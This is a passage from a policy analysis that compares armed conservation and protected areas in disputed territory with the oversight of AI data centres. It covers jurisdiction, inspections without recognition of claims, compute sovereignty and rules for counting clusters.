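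The rangers face armed groups that live in the park and make money from charcoal, fishing and farming there. An ambush in April 2020 killed 12 rangers. Rangers have carried out joint operations with the Congolese army and escorted civilian traffic on dangerous roads. The park has also built hydroelectric plants and sells the electricity.

Many residents came to see all this as the personal project of the park's managers, or as a small state inside the Congolese one. They had reason to, since the park could expel them from their fields, offer them jobs and supply their electricity. The rangers are still public employees under Congolese law, but a farmer who wants to challenge the park's policy has little influence over donors in Brussels. Joint operations could also help the rebels, because people who lost access to land sometimes paid armed groups to regain it and for protection.

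A drafter should therefore check who pays a force as well as who formally commands it. A security body that depended on AI companies for its budget, staff or equipment could end up answering mainly to them.

### Border land for the Army and Navy

The United States recently cited conservation as a reason for transferring public land to the armed forces. On 15 April 2025 Doug Burgum, the Interior secretary, announced that the Army would take over about 109,651 acres along the New Mexico border for three years. His department's *Secretary of the Interior Transfers Federal Lands Along New Mexico Border* (2025) said the land contains archaeological sites and habitat for 23 endangered species. Illegal crossings could damage both through trampling, off-road driving, fires and waste.

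The department also gave military and border reasons. The Army wanted more patrols and new barriers, and the transfer would let it help build the barriers "without delays or conflicts" from competing claims to the land. The Department of the Interior (2025) announced in July that Burgum had since transferred about 285 acres in Arizona to the Navy, and made similar remarks about erosion and damaged habitat. Another 760 acres in California followed, according to *Interior Transfers Public Land to Navy to Support Border Security* (2025).

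President Theodore Roosevelt set aside the Arizona and California land in 1907 to help prevent smuggling. The strip was 60 feet wide and ran along the border, according to Associated Press' *Judge refuses to block Trump administration from building border wall* (2026). The original purpose of these two areas was therefore border control, and conservation was added later.

Since 1958, the armed forces have generally needed an Act of Congress to take more than 5,000 acres of public land, except during a war or national emergency. President Trump declared an emergency at the border on his first day in office. Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, explained in WBHM's *Trump expands military use at the southern border. Are there legal limits?* that the declaration let Trump avoid asking Congress.

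### How military land changes what soldiers may do

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress had given that permission for Yellowstone in its 1883 law. On the border, the government relied on the status of the land.

Each zone, which the government calls a national defense area, became part of an existing base. The trespass law mentioned earlier applies on bases, and commanders have long had authority to keep order there. Soldiers could therefore detain people for trespassing in places where, a month earlier, the Border Patrol would have dealt with them. The soldiers then hand them over to civilian officers.

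The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, went further in *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026), concluding that soldiers may also arrest trespassers just after they leave a zone. The opinion relies on two exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act. One covers actions with a military purpose, and the other is a 2015 law that requires the defence secretary to protect the Defence Department's property and allows the secretary to give staff the power of arrest.

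The office accepted that some zones are mostly empty land with few signs, but replied that the 2015 law protects all of the department's grounds, occupied or not. It also said that a trespasser might be spying on troops or preparing an attack, which soldiers cannot know until they have stopped him.

Mirasola (2026), a law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, disagrees in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*. He notes that the 2015 law mentions work outside military property only for civilian employees, so it cannot be the "express" permission that soldiers need. The Pentagon's policy also says that the military-purpose exception does not cover a "subterfuge" to avoid the Act. Most seriously, he thinks the opinion's reasoning has no clear limit, because the government could describe other civilian work as a military mission and claim the same exception.

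Mirasola's reading of the 2015 law is more convincing, because Congress mentioned civilian staff whenever it addressed work off the base. The office has a better case inside the zones, where courts have long accepted that soldiers may arrest civilians. But those courts mostly considered working bases, and none had interpreted the 2015 law when the office wrote its opinion. CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* notes that the opinion is advisory and sets no precedent.

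### What the courts have said

Most rulings so far have addressed whether migrants knew they were entering a military zone. In May 2025 a New Mexico magistrate judge, Gregory Wormuth, dismissed trespass charges against 98 people because prosecutors had offered no facts showing that the defendants knew this, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Justice Department prosecutes migrants under new Title 50 charges*. In Texas, Judge Laura Enriquez wrote that there was "zero testimony" that one defendant had seen a sign or known about the zone, as reported in *Woman Acquitted of Crossing into Military Border Zone Is Latest Legal Blow* (2025). Prosecutors argue that the law does not require such knowledge, and that deliberately crossing the border illegally shows enough criminal intent.

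The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, found that prosecutors had charged at least 4,700 people with military trespass by March 2026. Courts had resolved more than 90% of the cases, and about 60% had ended with prosecutors dropping the charges or judges dismissing them. At least nine judges had found the prosecutions legally deficient. In most of the 1,300 records checked that gave a migrant's distance from a warning sign, the migrant had not come within 1,000 feet of one. Prosecutors refiled more than 1,600 cases after judges had found no probable cause.

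Some defendants in Texas pleaded guilty because fighting the charge could mean weeks or months in jail. One man in New Mexico spent 40 days in custody, largely because of a trespass charge. Wormuth later acquitted him of it because prosecutors had not shown that he was ever in the zone. Local officials knew little more than the migrants. ProPublica's *Why We Went Looking for National Defense Areas* reports that a county sheriff said nobody had given her office the exact boundaries.

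In October 2026 three groups sued over the New Mexico transfer, arguing that no statute allows the government to create such a zone from public land, according to Military Times' *Military takeover of New Mexico borderlands challenged in court* (2026). One plaintiff is the New Mexico Wildlife Federation, whose opposition casts some doubt on the claim that the transfer protects wildlife. Another, Battalion Search and Rescue, looks for missing migrants in the desert and has found more than 100 places where people died. It says the closures now keep its volunteers out.

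### Whether armed conservation works

There is a serious case for armed conservation. Kruger's poachers carried assault rifles, and rangers found a hand grenade and a rocket grenade, which are not useful for killing rhinos. Unarmed civilians could not safely arrest these gangs. In 2013 the park had fewer than 500 rangers, or about one for every 4,000 hectares. Reducing demand for horn in Asia might work better in the end, but it takes years, and the rhinos could be gone by then.

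Some residents also want armed rangers nearby. In a 2020 study of Garamba, another Congolese park, Kristof Titeca and colleagues found that people had largely accepted the rangers in return for protection from armed groups. Their support depended on continued protection.

The measured effects on poaching are less encouraging. Losses in Kruger were still rising when Lunstrum wrote, and they peaked at 827 rhinos in 2014. The official figure had fallen to 245 by 2020, but much of that drop came from there being fewer rhinos left to kill. The population had shrunk from roughly 9,000 to about 2,800, so poachers killed about 9% of the rhinos in both 2014 and 2020.

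A larger study by Tim Kuiper and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, covered 11 reserves in and around Kruger from 2017 to 2023. The reserves spent $74 million on protecting rhinos, mostly on rangers, dogs, helicopters and other ways of catching poachers. They made about 700 arrests, yet poachers killed 1,985 rhinos. The researchers found no statistical evidence that catching poachers reduced poaching. Cutting off the rhinos' horns reduced poaching by about 78% and used 1.2% of the budget.

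This suggests that making the target less valuable can achieve more than adding armed guards. The rangers may still have helped, since the reserves might have lost far more rhinos without any guards, and no manager would remove all of them to test this.

Close protection has worked better for mountain gorillas. In a 2011 study, Martha Robbins and colleagues compared gorilla groups in the Virunga mountains, which extend into Rwanda and Uganda. Groups that staff visited every day grew by about 4% a year, while groups with ordinary protection shrank slightly. Veterinary care explained up to 40% of the difference. Daily visits seem to have mattered a lot, but most of this work was monitoring and medicine, which do not require soldiers.

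Evidence on the harm to people is less systematic. Counts of poachers killed come from officials and journalists, and rarely include whether a suspect was armed or could have surrendered. In 2020 an independent panel reported that the conservation charity WWF had continued to support rangers in Salonga, a third Congolese park, after learning of alleged abuses. A government that wants to know how much armed conservation harms people would have to record injuries, evictions and complaints as carefully as it counts animals.

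The American border zones are even harder to judge. Border Patrol apprehensions fell from 1.5 million in fiscal year 2024 to fewer than 240,000 in 2025, according to CBS News, but the government had virtually closed the asylum system. The military's task force told The Texas Tribune in March 2026 that about 1,500 soldiers had made only 68 apprehensions in the zones. Mirasola wrote in August that the military had arrested hundreds. On either figure, the Border Patrol still made most of the apprehensions. The Interior Department's announcements gave no targets for habitat or endangered species, so nobody can use them to check whether the transfers helped.

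### Applying the four questions

The four questions for testing a pretext give different results in each case.

| | Do the powers fit the stated purpose? | Could a less intrusive body do the job? | Do the records give another reason? | Does the power end when the purpose does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowstone | Yes: soldiers expelled poachers and protected the geysers | Yes, once Congress paid for rangers | No strong sign of one in 1886; local business interests by 1917 | The Army's role ended, but the restrictions stayed |
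| Kruger | Mostly, against armed gangs | Partly: rangers could do much of it, and removing horns needs no soldiers | Yes: border control, and an army that needed a mission | Soldiers left and came back; rangers stayed paramilitary |
| Virunga | Partly: armed patrols fit, but running a power company goes well beyond guarding wildlife | Probably not while armed groups hold parts of the park | Yes, but openly: donors also wanted development and stability | No clear end before 2040 |
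| US border zones | Poorly for conservation, better for border control | Yes: civilian agencies already managed the land and policed the border | Yes, in public: patrols, barriers and arrests | Three years on paper, under a renewable emergency |

Conservation was clearly not the main reason for the border transfers. The presidential memorandum behind them is about sealing the border, and the Office of Legal Counsel defends the zones without relying on wildlife. The government has also waived environmental protections to build barriers elsewhere on the border. A judge halted that work in the Big Bend region of Texas in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Victory': Judge Blocks Trump's Big Bend Border Construction—For Now* (2026). That project belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so it is weak evidence about Burgum's sincerity, but it suggests that the administration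 puts border control ahead of conservation when they conflict.

However, officials openly announced the border purpose alongside the environmental one. The claim that the Army needed this land as a base is more likely to have been a pretext. The Army had no obvious use for miles of empty desert apart from border enforcement, and the Defense Department said the designation would let troops detain people accused of trespassing. One test is whether the Army would still have wanted the land if its soldiers could not detain people there.

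Lawmakers can guard against this by tying powers to particular conduct rather than to the status of the land. For example, a law could let soldiers stop an armed attack on a site but not detain someone merely for being there. This would also matter for data centres on military bases.

An expiry date on the military's role also needs a civilian replacement with staff and money. The cavalry returned to Yellowstone within a year of first leaving because Congress had created a civilian ranger service and then declined to fund it.

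## Learning from protected areas in disputed territory

A government can also declare a nature reserve in a place that another state claims, and the reserve may strengthen its own claim. In 1933 the British rulers of North Borneo made the island of Sipadan a bird sanctuary. They had already regulated the collection of turtle eggs there. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Sipadan to Malaysia instead of Indonesia, largely because of these measures. The judges saw them as the acts of a government that considered the island its own, and noted that neither Indonesia nor its former colonial ruler, the Netherlands, had protested.

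Courts give much less weight to a reserve that a state declares after a dispute has started, if the aim is to strengthen its claim. The other side still has reason to object, because silence can look like consent. More immediately, a reserve gives patrol boats a law to enforce and officials a reason to install cameras and sensors. Anyone who objects can also seem to be against protecting wildlife.

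*The Geopolitics of Protected Areas* (Ramutsindela, Guyot and colleagues, 2020) applies the term "geopolitical eco-frontiers" to places where states use conservation to secure their borders. For example, South Africa created the Caprivi Game Park in 1968, while it occupied Namibia, to control a strip of land and the people living there. *Environmentalism for Sovereignty's Sake* (Schwartzstein, 2022) describes Gebel Elba, an Egyptian national park in territory that Sudan also claims. Visitors need a permit, an approved tour operator and a police escort.

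### The Chagos Archipelago

Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed 1,500 to 2,000 inhabitants to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius has long claimed the islands, and many Chagossians want to return.

On 1 April 2010 the commissioner for the British Indian Ocean Territory proclaimed a marine protected area of about 640,000 square kilometres, on the instructions of David Miliband, the British foreign secretary. The government banned commercial fishing there, saying it wanted to protect some of the world's healthiest reefs. The protected area excluded the waters around Diego Garcia, where people at the military base could continue to fish for recreation.

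That December, newspapers published a leaked American diplomatic cable about a meeting in London in May 2009. According to the cable, Colin Roberts, the commissioner, told American diplomats that a marine park would "put paid to resettlement claims" by the former residents. A fishing ban would make it much harder to earn a living on the islands, although the proclamation did not itself forbid anyone to live there.

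The cable is strong evidence of a second motive, although Roberts had a reason to stress it because the Americans wanted the islands kept empty. It doesn't show why Miliband made the decision. In emails that Britain later disclosed in court, one official worried that a quick announcement a few weeks before a general election would look politically timed. English judges rejected the Chagossians' claim that the government had acted for an improper purpose. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the lower court should have admitted the cable as evidence, but that doing so would not have changed the result.

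Mauritius had more success, because it could win without proving a motive. In 2015 an arbitration tribunal ruled unanimously that Britain had broken the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by failing to give due regard to Mauritius's rights. Britain had promised in 1965 to preserve Mauritian fishing rights as far as practicable and to return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. The arbitrators noted that Britain had consulted the United States much more carefully than Mauritius. They did not assess whether the protected area was good for nature, and a majority declined to decide who owned the islands. A drafter could learn from this, since a court can check whether a government consulted people much more easily than it can establish what the government wanted.

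Britain kept the fishing ban, but in 2019 the International Court of Justice advised it to give up the islands. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty, under which it would keep Diego Garcia for 99 years and pay about £101 million a year, according to E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025). Mauritius could resettle the other islands.

The treaty is still not in force. Britain's Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation, and the United States withdrew its support, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reported that the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed in November to draw up a shared plan by the end of 2026. Later that month, the Mauritian foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, said his government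 would otherwise "have to decide on another course of action", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026).

Mauritius also plans to use conservation to show that it governs the Chagos Islands. It has promised to protect the sea effectively through its own protected area, with British help, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Mauritius* (2026). allAfrica's *Blue Justice Will Be the Real Test of the Chagos Deal* argues that Mauritius will need to "visibly exercise sovereignty" by patrolling the islands. It adds that keeping Britain's strict rules would protect wildlife but could repeat the dispossession of the Chagossians.

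Wildlife probably did benefit from the British reserve. Commercial fleets lost their fishing licences. In a 2025 study, Alice Trevail and colleagues found that about 95% of the recorded positions of tracked turtles, manta rays and seabirds were inside the boundary. This shows that the boundary is well placed, but it doesn't show how many animals the fishing ban saved. Illegal fishing continued, and marine heatwaves in 2015 and 2016 killed much of the coral.

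### Scarborough Shoal

China and the Philippines both claim Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. China took control of it in 2012 after a stand-off, and has blocked Filipino fishermen even though an international tribunal declared it a traditional fishing ground in 2016, according to *China eyes stricter Scarborough Shoal measures, accuses PHL of reef damage* (Basilio, 2026). The tribunal did not decide who owned the shoal.

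In September 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, approved a nature reserve of about 3,500 hectares on the shoal's north-eastern rim. Its stated purpose was to keep the ecosystem diverse and stable. The Philippines protested the next day and demanded that China withdraw the plan, according to TRT World's *Philippines protests China's Scarborough Shoal reserve plan*. Philippine officials called the plan a "clear pretext for occupation". The following week, Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at Philippine government vessels near the shoal, and two ships collided. TRT World's *Chinese, Philippine ships collide near disputed South China Sea shoal* reported that China blamed the Philippines for the collision.

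China issued detailed rules on 1 August 2026 for the reserve at the shoal, which it calls Huangyan Dao. The rules ban fishing and collecting coral or giant clams there without approval, according to Global Times' *China issues measures for Huangyan Dao reserve prohibiting unauthorized fishing* (2026). The four bodies that issued them include the coast guard and the Ministry of Natural Resources, which is responsible for the points from which China measures its territorial sea. The coast guard's role is little evidence of a motive beyond conservation, because a fishing ban needs enforcement, but the ministry's work on the territorial sea has no obvious connection with protecting coral.

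Chinese state media have been fairly open about the wider aim. Feng (2026), in *China strengthens Huangyan Dao control through PLA, CCG drills, reserve rules*, described the reserve rules alongside naval exercises and practice in towing away intruding ships. Chinese experts told the newspaper that all these measures strengthened "routine and effective governance" of the shoal, which is close to what international courts look for when two states claim the same place. This is a newspaper's account, however, not an internal record. The timing also suggests a wider aim, because China had published its territorial sea baselines around the shoal ten months before approving the reserve. But timing and place alone cannot prove that aim, since the reef was damaged and restricting fishing is a normal way to protect a reef.

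The best reason to doubt the stated purpose is that the 2016 tribunal found China had tolerated destructive harvesting of giant clams by Chinese fishermen. Basilio reports that a newer Chinese government study attributes the reef's problems partly to illegal fishing and pollution from Philippine boats, although Chinese government researchers described the reef as healthy in 2024. China controls access to the shoal, so independent scientists cannot easily check either account, and there is no good evidence yet that the reserve has helped wildlife.

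The Philippines has not accepted the new rules. It gives fishermen fuel, food and equipment so they will keep going to disputed waters, and it has deposited its own chart of the shoal with the United Nations. The United States rejected the reserve again in August because it could keep Filipinos out of their traditional fishing grounds, according to webindia123's *US rejects China's "nature reserve" plan at Scarborough Reef, backs Philippines* (2026).

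### The Aegean islets

In January 1996 Greece and Turkey nearly went to war over Imia (Kardak in Turkish), two uninhabited rocks less than four nautical miles from the Turkish coast. Greece was already using conservation as evidence of ownership. *Border Natures* (Levidis, 2021) found that the Greek prime minister had carried a memorandum on the rocks' "environmental dimension". According to the memorandum, Greece had studied the area since 1984 without any Turkish objection, and this work had led to the area's registration as a habitat needing protection.

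Levidis also describes an earlier Greek plan, citing a newspaper report from the same month. Four ministries, including Defence, wanted to put a metal flag, a small dock, a hut and a church on every rock in the Aegean. Environmentalists and students would visit, and eventually each rock would have a permanent resident. Levidis concludes that the aim was to secure territory without using force. If the report was accurate, the plan, like the Chagos cable, shows officials thinking about sovereignty while they designed a conservation programme. But the government never carried it out, so it is only indirect evidence about what came later.

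Greece included Imia in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected natural sites. Turkey complained to the European Commission in 1998, and complained again in 2018 after Greece passed a law covering 446 Natura sites. The Turkish Foreign Ministry said it had no objection to the EU's environmental aims, but accused Greece of exploiting them. A few months later the Greek president used the list of sites to make a point about territory. He argued that all of Greece's Natura sites were within Greek and EU borders, whatever their size and whether or not anyone lived there, according to Ekathimerini's *Greece, Turkey Lock Horns Over Sovereignty in the Aegean Sea* (2018).

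However, the choice of sites is weak evidence of a pretext. EU members have to propose Natura sites on scientific grounds, and Greece could hardly leave out the disputed islets without seeming to doubt its own claim. The same problem arose in 2025, when Greece published a map of a new marine park in the southern Aegean. Protothema's *Greece's strategic signal through the Marine Parks* (2025) argued that leaving out Kinaros, Levitha and two smaller islets would have implied that Greece accepted Turkey's doubts about who owned them. The Greek foreign ministry said it had used purely environmental criteria. Both statements could be true, since a government that believes it owns an island can't include it or leave it out without seeming to take a position on ownership.

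The park still needs final approval. In October 2026, 30 months after announcing it, the Greek government submitted the draft decree to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court (Florou 2026, *Θαλάσσιο Πάρκο Νοτίου Αιγαίου*). The park would cover more than 9,000 square kilometres of sea, home to over a third of Greece's monk seals, and would ban bottom trawling. reporter.gr's *Εθνικό Θαλάσσιο Πάρκο Νοτίου Αιγαίου* reports that it would place no restrictions on works that serve only national defence. Conservation rules have sometimes restrained Greek soldiers, though. Levidis notes that in 2005 the armed forces stopped live-fire exercises on two other islets because rare falcons bred there.

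Turkey has now copied the method. On 16 August 2026 it published decrees creating two marine parks, one covering about 21,706 square kilometres, according to Calea Europeană's *Atena consideră „ilegală” înființarea de către Turcia a două parcuri marine*. Greece called them illegal wherever they extend beyond Turkish waters, as AzerNEWS reported in *Greece calls Türkiye's new Aegean marine parks illegal*. Daily Sabah's *Greek-Turkish tensions rise as Athens seeks EU support* described Turkey's decision as merely a way to protect marine life, but an opinion article in the same newspaper, *Beating Greece in its own game* (Şahin, 2026), presented the parks as an answer to Greece's.

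Sea life could benefit from this rivalry if both governments enforced their rules. Schwartzstein warns that it often gets no such benefit, because many border reserves are "paper parks" with little funding or real protection.

### Inspection without recognition

People who accept a permit or an inspection may seem to accept the authority behind it. If the Philippine government told all its fishermen to ask China for approval to fish at Scarborough Shoal, China could present this as acceptance of its rule, though a request from one fisherman alone would prove little.

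A country could have the same worry about foreign inspectors, who need its permission to enter its data centres. If American officials came under a US law that claimed authority over those data centres, and the country let them in without comment, the United States might later cite the visit as a precedent. The country might therefore refuse entry for a reason unrelated to hidden chips. An agreement that treats refusal as a violation should first remove this excuse.

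Taiwan would be the hardest case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it. Taiwan would not accept a treaty that made the Chinese government responsible for Taiwanese sites, and China would probably reject one that listed Taiwan as a state. A treaty could avoid this problem by following the IAEA, which has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades without recognising it as a state.

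The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offers a more general solution. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. Under Article IV, joining does not require a country to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's, and nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. Article VII lets each member with voting rights appoint its own citizens as observers, who may enter any station at any time. Under Article VIII, observers are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction while they do this work.

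Britain and Argentina claim some of the same land in Antarctica. Without the Antarctic Treaty, a British observer who asked permission to visit an Argentine station there might concede Argentina's claim, and one who entered without permission might assert Britain's. Under Article IV of the treaty, the visit does neither. Countries have carried out dozens of inspections on these terms, including American visits to Soviet stations during the Cold War.

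The Antarctic system also avoids the permit problem at Scarborough Shoal. The countries with voting rights approve specially protected areas together. Visitors get any entry permit they need from a member government, normally their own, so scientists never have to ask a rival claimant for permission.

These arrangements are easier in Antarctica, where there are few secrets to steal and the treaty clearly forbids military bases and nuclear explosions. Observers can report a violation but cannot close a station. Few governments would give foreign inspectors such free access to an AI data centre, but governments could adopt the treaty's protection for territorial claims and set much tighter limits on where inspectors may go. This would require an agreement, because a US law denying any claim to jurisdiction would not bind another country. The agreement could say that inspectors enter with the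 host's consent, and that no government may use a visit as evidence of authority over the site or the land beneath it.

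## Testing whether data centres are like protected land

Arguments about AI that draw on the history of parks and reserves rely on a territorial analogy, which treats computing as land with borders, occupants and a controlling state. The analogy suits a data centre's physical site, which has a fence, a gate and an address, but it is weaker for some of the most valuable things inside, which can be sent out over a cable.

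The table compares data centres with protected land, and its last column gives the conservation lesson that still applies despite each difference. The comparison is an analogy rather than a research finding, so a drafter should accept a lesson only if the argument for it also works for computing.

| Feature | Protected land | AI data centre | Lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place | The land stays where it is | The building stays, but the work can move to another site | Tie powers to conduct, not to the status of the land |
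| Clear boundary | A line on a map, which people may not know about | Obvious walls, but one cluster can extend over several buildings | Tell people exactly where a rule applies |
| Visibility | Patrols can find felled trees and carcasses | Outsiders can see the building but not what it computes | Whoever controls access also controls the evidence |
| People living inside | Often, and the state may evict them | None, though staff work there and customers depend on it | Keep the trust of people who might report violations |
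| Power of the owner | Villagers often have no legal title | Owners are rich companies with good lawyers | Check who pays the guards |
| Exclusive control by one state | Usual, except in disputed territory | Rare, because several states have some authority | Let inspectors in without conceding a legal claim |
| Copying or moving what is protected | Nobody can copy a rhino or a reef | Anyone with access can copy model weights, and chips fit in a lorry | Make the target less valuable to a thief |

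The biggest difference is that model weights can be copied. A poacher leaves a carcass, so rangers can count their losses, but a spy who copies weights leaves the originals in place. An agency that guarded weights could therefore report a perfect record for years after a theft. Lawmakers should judge it by whether hired testers can get in, since counting what remains would not reveal a theft. As with removing rhinos' horns, a developer can make theft less rewarding by encrypting the weights, so that a stolen copy is useless without the keys. Chips are more like rhinos because an inspector can count them.

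Nobody lives in a data centre, so monitoring one does not require evictions like those in Thailand or the Chagos Islands. But a small customer can be in a similar position to a villager. If an agency closes a building, a university laboratory that rents a few machines there may lose its work without a chance to object.

Park authorities could often ignore villagers, but a large cloud company can sue an agency for years or hire away its best engineers. An agency that is too friendly to the company may therefore be a greater danger than one that bullies it. The company's strength does not necessarily protect its customers, because a company that wants defence contracts might hand over their records with little resistance.

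### Why location does not settle control

A government can claim legal authority over a data centre on several grounds. The territorial principle covers what happens on its own land. The nationality principle covers its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Another government may claim authority because its people use the site and have data there.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often these claims overlap. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded the nationality of each project's operator. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or supplied cloud services there.

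| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, except China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not known | 53% | 36% | 25% |

A foreign government may have some authority over a data centre in another country if one of its own companies operates it. Both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data held abroad. Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for a claim that a government could not otherwise make. They add that actual control also depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries.

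The researchers also estimate how far American claims could reach worldwide. They take another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or about 76%.

This is a very rough figure, because it combines a share of computing capacity with a share of money. It also assumes that US companies run none of the projects whose operator is unknown. If they ran about 75% of those projects by value, the same share as for projects with known operators, the total would be about 89%. However, the dataset probably misses many Chinese projects, which would make the American share look too large. The researchers also began by asking a search tool about each country's "sovereign" projects, so the sample may over-represent government-sponsored ones. Their data collection ended in 2024, before the largest recent sites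 were built.

Even if the true share is much lower than 76%, the United States can learn more about chips already abroad through operators than through export controls. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries. Negotiations would probably be harder if an intelligence agency made the demands, because the host would have to consider whether its own government's data was the real target.

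### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Many governments now want what they call compute sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the idea into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

The researchers studied the public cloud, where anyone can rent computers, and covered nine leading providers with about 70% of the global market. They found 225 cloud regions, or groups of large, connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had chips suited only to running finished ones.

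The United States had 26 of the AI regions on its territory, China had 22 and the European Union had 27, so Europe looks as strong as the United States at this first level. But The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that US companies ran 87 AI hubs worldwide. If sovereignty also requires a domestic owner, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The third level would probably disqualify the Europeans too, since most of the chips come from Nvidia, and even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan to make them.

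The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out clusters that companies build for themselves or for a single customer, including some of the largest training sites. The census is therefore better evidence of who depends on whom than of where the most dangerous models might come from.

The researchers say the most relevant level depends on what a government wants to achieve. Territory matters most if a monitoring agency wants to enter a building or cut its power, the owner's nationality if the agency wants records, and the supplier's nationality if it wants to attach conditions to chip sales.

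Governments are also trying to change who owns and controls this infrastructure. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers, whose standards for European ownership and location depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now insist on full control of operations, and some on majority local ownership. American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

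A home government's power can extend well beyond inspections. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* claims that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models for users worldwide. Axon advises governments on AI sovereignty, so a drafter should check the claim against the order before relying on it. If the claim is right, foreign users lost access to the models wherever the data centres were.

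The United States therefore has a reason not to overuse its power over operators. Each demand that a host country considers unfair gives it a reason to replace the American operator with a local one, and the United States would then lose access to the records.

### One site and four governments

Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs a data centre in Kenya with American chips, and a German developer rents them to train a model for sale in Europe. This combination is plausible. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Kenya, Chile, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia, and American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

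Each government in this example has a different kind of power.

| Government | Connection | What it could do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The building is on its territory | Inspect the site, cut the power or seize the chips under its own law | Records that the operator keeps in China |
| China | The operator is Chinese | Order the company to hand over records or drop a customer | A right to enter the building without Kenya's consent |
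| United States | An American company designed the chips | Put conditions on the export licence or refuse more chips | A way to enforce those conditions inside the building |
| European Union | The developer will sell the model in Europe | Demand documents, test the model or fine the developer | A right to inspect the machines |

Now suppose somebody reports that the training run is much larger than the developer declared. The American licence allows US officials to visit, and Kenya lets them in. They count the chips and find them all there, but the count doesn't show how large the run is, so they ask for the usage logs, which are in China. The operator refuses because a 2021 Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval.

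The United States could stop selling chips to the company, but the chips it already has would keep running. Kenya could cut the power, but might not want to lose a large investment over a suspicion. The European Commission could ask the developer for its training records, but the developer might have altered them. The best way to check would be to compare the developer's records with the operator's logs and the site's electricity use. This would require at least three of the governments to cooperate.

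If an American company ran the same building, the United States could use the 2018 CLOUD Act to demand data that the company controlled, wherever it was stored. The law is for criminal investigations, so it would not support routine inspections. But changing the operator would still give the United States access to far more information, even though the chips would stay where they were.

Armed force would add little in either version. American soldiers could not lawfully enter the building without Kenya's consent, and if they did enter, they would find the same racks the export officials had already counted.

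### When a rule counts one building at a time

Executive Order 14110 shows the problem with rules tied to a single site. Its reporting threshold for clusters counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" (Federal Register, 2023). The same capacity spread over several sites therefore fell outside the definition, even if one company owned all of it and used it to train one model.

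This was a flaw in the definition, whatever a company's intentions. A developer may use several sites simply because no single place can supply enough electricity. The flaw mattered more for medium-sized sites that could work together than for the very largest sites, such as OpenAI's campus at Abilene, which would be about ten times over the threshold on its own.

The order's separate threshold for training runs partly made up for this, because it applied wherever the chips were. But its temporary definition of a dangerous model, used for foreign customers of American cloud providers, had the same weakness as the definition of a cluster. A model counted only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and happened on a cluster in a single data centre.

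The Department of Commerce removed the problem in its proposed rule, Federal Register (2024), by dropping the words about a single data centre and counting any machines with connections above 300 gigabits a second. The rule also moved the duty from the building to the company by applying to "covered U.S. persons", which included American companies and their foreign branches.

A rule based on the company can also leave a gap. The proposal covered organisations formed under American law and individuals located in the United States, so it was unclear whether a foreign company that directly owned a cluster on American soil would have to report it. A better law would cover every large cluster in the country and every large cluster that a domestic company runs abroad. It would also add together all the machines working on the same training run, as the EU does when it counts a run's total operations.

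Heim and colleagues likewise aim their proposals at the legal entity that owns and operates data centres, rather than at each physical location. They warn that AI work could still move to countries with weaker oversight, so they think such a scheme can succeed only if several countries adopt it. Parks have a similar problem when animals cross a border, although animals don't move to avoid oversight.

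### The older argument about cyberspace

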